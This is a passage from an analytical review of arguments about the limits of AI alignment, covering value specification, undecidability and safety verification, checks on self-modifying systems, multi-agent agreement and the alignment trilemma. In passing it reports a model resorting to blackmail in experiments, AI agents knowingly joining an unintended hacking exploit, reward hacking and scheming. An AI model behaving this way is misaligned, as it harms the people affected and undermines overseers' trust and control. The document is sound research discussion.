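The estimate of k in the scheming calculation depends on how complicated human values are and how much information about them a model already contains. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines someone who wants to save their mother from a burning building and wishes for her to be far from its centre. A genie could grant this by throwing her out of the building. Adding that she must survive isn't enough, because she could survive with terrible burns. Each added condition leaves out others. Yudkowsky concludes that a finite program could reproduce all of a person's judgments, but that it need not be short.

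Suppose specifying human values takes a billion bits. Conveying them all through yes-or-no judgments would take a developer at least a billion judgments, and many more if some were wrong. This is a powerful argument against learning values from feedback if the system begins with no information about people. A pretrained model begins with some, so the developer only has to convey the bits it is still missing.

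Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models already hold much of this information in a usable form. He notes that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions and followed the intended meaning of requests rather than the literal one. Developers could therefore ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. Barnett accepted a discussion participant's summary of this as a very short program, "call GPT and ask it what's good", which can be short because the model contains the rest of the information.

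An opponent replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is a short program too, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger would lack context and be slower and less capable than the system asking for advice, whereas a model's knowledge of values can be part of the same system that makes the decisions. This answers the comparison well, but having a short program for finding the information does not guarantee that the system will act on it.

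If a model has about a million concepts, roughly 2²⁰, 20 bits are enough to pick out one of them. That is a tiny fraction of a billion bits, but they have to be the right 20, because "what people value" is close to "what people say they value" and "what raters approve of". If the training questions never distinguish the first of these concepts from the last, a million ratings can rule out every other concept and still leave both, as in the two-world argument. Hubinger points out that the outcome then depends on which suitable goal is simplest to specify given the model's picture of the world.

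Judgments as good as an ordinary person's may also be insufficient when a powerful system searches for whatever they rate most highly. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They use this example to argue that such a system wouldn't scheme, but it also shows how a search can exploit mistakes in a learned judgment. If a classifier wrongly rates one plan in a million as excellent, a system that considers ten plans will rarely encounter such a plan, but one that considers ten million almost certainly will.

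### Knowing values and acting on them

Yudkowsky replied that he had never argued that a superintelligence would misunderstand people through lack of knowledge. He says the complexity of values matters because developers have to get the values into what the system wants, which is different from getting them into what it can predict. Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares about human values. But he argues that Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also treated specifying values as a hard problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, for example, Nate Soares called it "pretty realistic" that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room after being told to fill a cauldron. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail dramatically at such tasks.

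Information theory supports Yudkowsky's distinction. The data-processing inequality sets an upper limit on how much information about people's values a system's actions can carry, but no lower limit. A swindler may know exactly what a victim wants and use that knowledge against them. A model could have complete information about human values and still act on something other than those values.

This doesn't show that getting a model to act on its knowledge is difficult. GPT-4 also carried out people's intentions in practice, and one of Barnett's commenters asked for evidence that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Another suggested that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the important question is whether they do so robustly. A robust system would not also care about things that conflict with those preferences, would apply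 its values correctly in new situations, and would keep doing so when it became much better at achieving its goals. Developers can test the first two conditions to some extent, but the third is harder to test before such a system exists.

Yudkowsky also doubts that everyday human values are the right ones to give a superintelligence. He would prefer concepts such as "low impact" or "corrigibility" (roughly, accepting correction). He argues that these are not in the training data because people don't have them as values. One reply is that people do write about these concepts. A model may therefore have learned them, though probably from far fewer examples than it has of ordinary kindness or honesty.

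The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give some evidence that training can change which of a model's concepts guide its actions. Claude probably understood that blackmail was wrong before it was trained on ethical advice, so its misconduct more likely fell because the training changed which concepts it acted on than because it gained new knowledge.

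## Claims from undecidability, verification and conflicting preferences

Even if training gives a model good values, its developers will want to confirm this before relying on it. Several papers argue that they can't, because no algorithm can decide whether a program is safe. The argument rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

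*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had already applied this kind of reasoning to programs that might harm people. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further and concludes that nobody can verify the safety of any truly general AI system in a lasting way.

### Safe programs that nobody can certify

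The proof of Rice's theorem uses Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and must stop any that would open a safe. For any program x, one can write a new program that first runs x in isolation and then opens the safe. The new program is harmless exactly when x never halts. A gatekeeper who judged every program correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

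If a program ever opens the safe, running it long enough will reveal this, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so proving that this program never opens the safe would prove the conjecture.

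Adding more rules for recognizing safe programs still leaves some safe programs unrecognized. For example, a program could search for a proof, under a given set of rules, that it will never open a vault, and open the vault if it finds one. Sound rules can't allow such a proof, because finding it would make the program open the vault. The program therefore searches forever and never opens the vault, so it is safe, but the rules can't be used to prove it.

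Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that a program only doubles a number and prints the result. A gatekeeper can also reject every program that comes without a proof of safety. It will reject some harmless programs but never accept a dangerous one, even if an AI system deliberately writes confusing programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical.

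Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must handle arbitrary programs, so it can't assume anything about how a program was built. The arbitrary program plays the same role here as the independent target does in the arguments about feedback. If the builder designed the program so that its safety follows from its structure, the builder's knowledge of that structure is side information that a proof can use.

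*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But developers don't need to predict everything a system does. The programmers of a strong chess program can prove that its next move will be legal, even though they may not be able to predict the move.

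### Building systems from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) respond to the undecidability argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can check an arbitrary AI system, but propose building systems from a finite set of components and operations, where the components provably have the desired property and the operations provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and infinitely many such systems can be built.

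They also describe a simpler construction. A judge function examines each output of a model, and if it rejects the output, the system returns a default that the judge accepts. Every output that leaves the system is therefore one the judge accepts. The model must always halt, or the judge might never receive an output to examine. This is easy to arrange, because an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, and a developer can stop any other program after a set time.

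Halting alone is a much weaker guarantee than the paper's title suggests. It makes exhaustive checking possible in principle, because a system that always halts and takes inputs of L bits has only 2^L cases to test. But a computer testing a billion cases per second would need about 40 trillion years to test every 100-bit input, which is about a dozen characters of text. Pérez-Acle proves a related result for programs with a time limit. A checker that is always correct must run for essentially the whole time limit on some programs.

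The judge function avoids exhaustive testing, but someone has to define it. This is trivial for some properties, such as whether a probability lies between 0 and 1, but nobody has a comparable function for whether an action is good. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and leave it aside. The judge would also have to detect outputs that are harmless separately but harmful together. The undecidability argument therefore mostly reduces to the older problem of specifying the target. Today's language models add another problem because training produces no proof about their behaviour.

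Gumbau Mezquita objects that the restriction to finite, halting systems doesn't help enough. Exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds across all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this matters because a system that modifies itself could end up in any of them. The theorem only rules out a general procedure, so a developer may still be able to prove that one particular design is safe in every configuration it can reach.

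The paper's theorem about self-modification has the same form. It assumes that a modification step turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next step will change its status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but this doesn't follow. Suppose an AI system may rewrite its planning code every night but can't alter a filter that blocks all unapproved actions. A proof that the filter works covers every future version, even though the versions behave differently. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to suitably restricted modifications, but counts the restriction as a loss of generality. In this example, the restriction limits what the system may do, but not necessarily how well it plans.

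Another of the paper's theorems is that, for any schedule of finite tests known in advance, some program behaves well on every tested input and badly on all others. This is correct, and it is a good reason not to treat a perfect test score as proof. But the checker in this theorem sees only test results, never code, and the program's behaviour on untested inputs is unrelated to its behaviour on tested ones, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Someone who can read the code may be able to verify its behaviour on infinitely many inputs at once, as with a one-line program that returns 0 whatever its input.

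Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system couldn't supervise the first, because any adequate supervisor would be equally hard to verify. But a supervisor that only checks proofs, as Lean's proof checker does, can be much simpler than the system it supervises.

### Checking a system that keeps changing

Developers usually rely on imperfect checks, which have many chances to fail when a system keeps modifying itself. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a check can keep the total risk bounded without stopping improvement. Let δₙ be the probability that the check accepts an unsafe change at step n, and aₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Bounded risk requires the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, and continued improvement requires the sum of all the aₙ to be infinite.

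Scrivens proves that

aₙ ≤ C δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much safe and unsafe changes resemble each other, and β is between 0 and 1. With δₙ = 1/n² and β = 0.75, aₙ is at most C/n^1.5. These values add up to about 2.6C over all steps, so the check accepts only a limited number of safe changes on average. The result covers risks that shrink at least as fast as some power of n greater than 1. If the risk shrinks more slowly, a check can sometimes meet both conditions.

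Scrivens also calculates how many safe changes the best possible check could accept over a fixed number of steps. In one example, the check measures a single quantity whose values follow one bell curve for safe changes and another for unsafe ones, with averages one standard deviation apart. If the check may accept 1% of unsafe changes, it can accept at most 9.2% of safe ones. If it may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones.

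These limits hold only if safe and unsafe changes overlap in what the check measures, meaning that any measurements possible for a safe change are also possible for an unsafe one. There need not be any overlap when the check measures all of a model's parameters, because in Scrivens's model each change is either safe or unsafe. The overlap arises when the check reduces a change to a few measurements that leave out part of what makes it safe.

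The limits also assume that the measurements don't become more informative as the system changes. Suppose the check could make 25 measurements of each change, all as informative as the first and with independent errors. The bell curves would be five standard deviations apart, and a check that accepted one unsafe change in a million could accept about 60% of safe ones. About 4 ln n measurements at step n, or 55 at the millionth step, are enough to keep accepting at least half of all safe changes while δₙ falls as 1/n². Under these assumptions, both conditions hold forever, with the number of measurements per change growing slowly. Additional measurements don't help if they all miss the same flaw.

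Scrivens presents formal proof as the alternative. Suppose a robot's path stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and a change of size r in its parameters moves the path by at most 4r metres. Every change smaller than 0.5 is then safe, because it moves the path by less than 2 metres. In general, if the safety margin is m and a change of size r moves the path by at most Lr, a check can accept every change smaller than m/L without accepting an unsafe one.

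This check also classifies changes by one measurement, their distance from a version known to be safe. The theorem does not rule it out because no unsafe change lies within the allowed distance, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap there. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends more on how informative the measurement is than on whether the check uses proof or classification. The proof covers only the listed situations, and the system must stay close to its original version unless somebody verifies a new one, so it could accept infinitely many changes and still improve only a little.

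A test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, shows that this method is far from certifying good conduct. Scrivens counted a changed model as safe if it predicted text not much worse than before. All 50 changes tested within the permitted distance met this standard, but so did 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The bound on how much a change could matter was an estimate with a safety factor of five, so the result wasn't a proof. The test also capped the distance at 2.53, so it didn't test the distance of about 97 that the formula m/L would have allowed.

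### Agreement among many people about many aims

A specification for a judge or a proof has to come from people, who may want different things. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication it takes to bring people and AI systems into agreement. There are N agents, including both, and M objectives. For each objective, any two agents' estimates must differ by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi's lower bound says that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of

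M N² log(1/ε)

bits, even if every agent reasons perfectly and has unlimited computing power.

With 100 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 1/1,024, the formula gives 100,000 bits, if we take the unspecified constant to be 1 and use logarithms to base 2. This is about 12.5 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Nayebi also gives procedures that always reach agreement when the agents have unlimited computing power, so the bound sets a minimum amount of communication but does not make agreement impossible.

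The number of bits required grows in proportion to M because agreement about one objective doesn't help with the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), proves the bound by constructing M separate tasks. Real objectives are often related. If 100 rules of conduct all follow from five principles, and everyone can work out the rules from the principles, they only need to agree on the principles. The figure above then falls to 5,000 bits. Agents that have learned similar things from pretraining or ordinary life may also begin close to agreement.

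The factor N² is less secure. The proof in the earlier version adds up the communication needed for every pair of agents, but one agent could collect everybody's information and send out the result. With ten agents, this takes 18 messages, although there are 45 pairs. People also may not care whether their AI systems agree with each other, as long as each agrees with them.

According to Nayebi, two agents with limited computing power could need a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long to agree, even if they start with shared beliefs and accept a loose standard of agreement. But this is an upper limit for one procedure, in which the agents must closely imitate perfect reasoners, so it doesn't show that every procedure would take that long.

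Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because random sampling misses rare situations. If two agents disagree only about an event with a probability of one in a trillion, random sampling needs roughly a trillion samples to find the disagreement. Developers who think of the event can ask about it or build a test around it instead. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety, though the danger remains for events that nobody has thought of.

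Agents can also agree and all be wrong. If they share a mistake from the start, they already meet Nayebi's condition without exchanging any bits.

### Values that differ between people and contexts

The "alignment trilemma", proposed in November 2025, is the claim that no system trained on human feedback can simultaneously represent diverse human values closely, withstand attacks and changing conditions, and need only a manageable amount of data and computation. According to this claim, the data and computation needed to achieve the first two for a worldwide population grow exponentially with the number of features that describe a context.

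With 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is a child or whether the question is medical, there are 1,048,576 contexts. If the right answer in each context is unrelated to the right answers in the others, the system needs feedback on every context, because an attacker could pick one that the training missed. But if each feature changes the value of an answer by a fixed amount, 21 numbers describe the values in every context. Allowing every pair of features to interact raises this to 211. Even if 1,000 groups of people each had their own 211 numbers, the system would have only 211,000 to learn.

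Learning human values therefore takes exponential data only if those values vary almost independently across contexts. Diversity among people isn't enough. Computation is a slightly different matter, because even a short rule can be very hard to find, as with a cipher. But a lower bound on that computation would apply to human values only if they were similarly hard to work out, and people seem to learn each other's values without exponential effort.

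Conflicting preferences create another kind of limit. If 60% of people want one answer to a question and 40% want the opposite, any single answer disappoints at least 40% of them, and more feedback won't change this. If the system's input identifies who is asking, it can often give each person the answer they want, but not when one decision affects everybody, such as whether to build a road.

Combining people's rankings can also fail to produce a consistent result. Suppose three people rank three options, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single ranking agrees with all three majorities, even though we know everyone's full ranking. We still need a fair way to decide, which may take into account how strongly people feel, and rankings leave that out.

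### Großmann's case against solving alignment

Großmann (2026) combines many of these arguments in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, which argues that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody could guarantee reaching one if it existed, and that aligned systems could still harm society.

The argument about the target starts from the fact that people disagree and change their minds. Großmann adds that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them, for instance if living with AI makes people more willing to let it act independently. Feedback collected today would then be a less reliable guide to what people want in ten years. This is a strong argument against training a system once and never revising it, but a weaker one against keeping a system up to date. Many aims also aren't seriously in dispute. Großmann describes a hacking incident involving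 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents recognized that an attack was unintended but took part anyway. One noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope". Neither disagreement about values nor a lack of information explains this.

Großmann's claim that alignment is unsolvable is based partly on undecidability and on proofs that even simple properties of neural networks can be hard to verify. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. "Not solvable" therefore means that there is no general guarantee that a complex system will be aligned in every situation it might encounter. One response that Großmann considers, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Its guarantees hold only if the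 model and the specification are accurate enough.

Großmann answers the objection that a system doesn't have to be perfect by arguing that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a billion uses will fail about once a day if people use it a billion times a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and whether people can contain it. People could tolerate a daily mistake in a recipe but not a daily release of a dangerous virus. The argument shows that some uses need extremely reliable safeguards, but it doesn't show that such safeguards are impossible.

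The last part of the case concerns the combined effects of systems and doesn't depend on information or computation. Großmann reports a study by Shen and colleagues in which organizations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. The underlying models had been trained to follow Claude's constitution. In an older example, a program sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, and the program responds by sending still more. Großmann grants that none of the studies of AI groups shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Still, it is plausible that good systems can produce bad results together, as well-meaning people sometimes do. Großmann recommends monitoring the effects of AI on society and making institutions more resilient. He regards alignment research as useful for reducing risk but not as a complete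 solution.

The table sets out what each claim establishes and what it depends on.

| Claim | What is proved | Key premise | Type of limit | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify AI safety | No algorithm judges every program correctly | The program can be any program | Bar to a universal checker | Proofs are possible for systems built to allow them |
| Safety certificates can't outlast self-modification | No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next change affects its safety | Any starting program, and changes that can make a safe one unsafe | Bar to a universal checker | Unrestricted changes need new checks |
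| Tests can't establish safety | Some program passes any planned finite tests and fails elsewhere | The checker sees only test results | Worst case | Passing tests isn't proof |
| Repeated checks stop either risk or progress | Bounded risk limits how many safe changes a check accepts | Safe and unsafe changes overlap, and measurements don't improve | Bar under these premises, otherwise a cost | Long-running systems need better measurements or proofs |
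| Aligning to all human values is intractable | Agreement can take on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits | Separate objectives and unfavourable starting beliefs | Worst-case cost | Unrelated objectives are expensive to settle |
| Reward hacking is inevitable | Random sampling takes very long to find rare disagreements | Agents can't search for them directly | Worst-case cost | Unimagined situations remain dangerous |
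| The alignment trilemma | An exponential cost for diverse values and robustness together | For data, values nearly independent across contexts | Cost | Idiosyncratic values need their own feedback |
| Alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient | No new theorem | Success means a guarantee in all conditions | Worst case, plus evidence about groups | Narrow aims are achievable, and society needs other safeguards |
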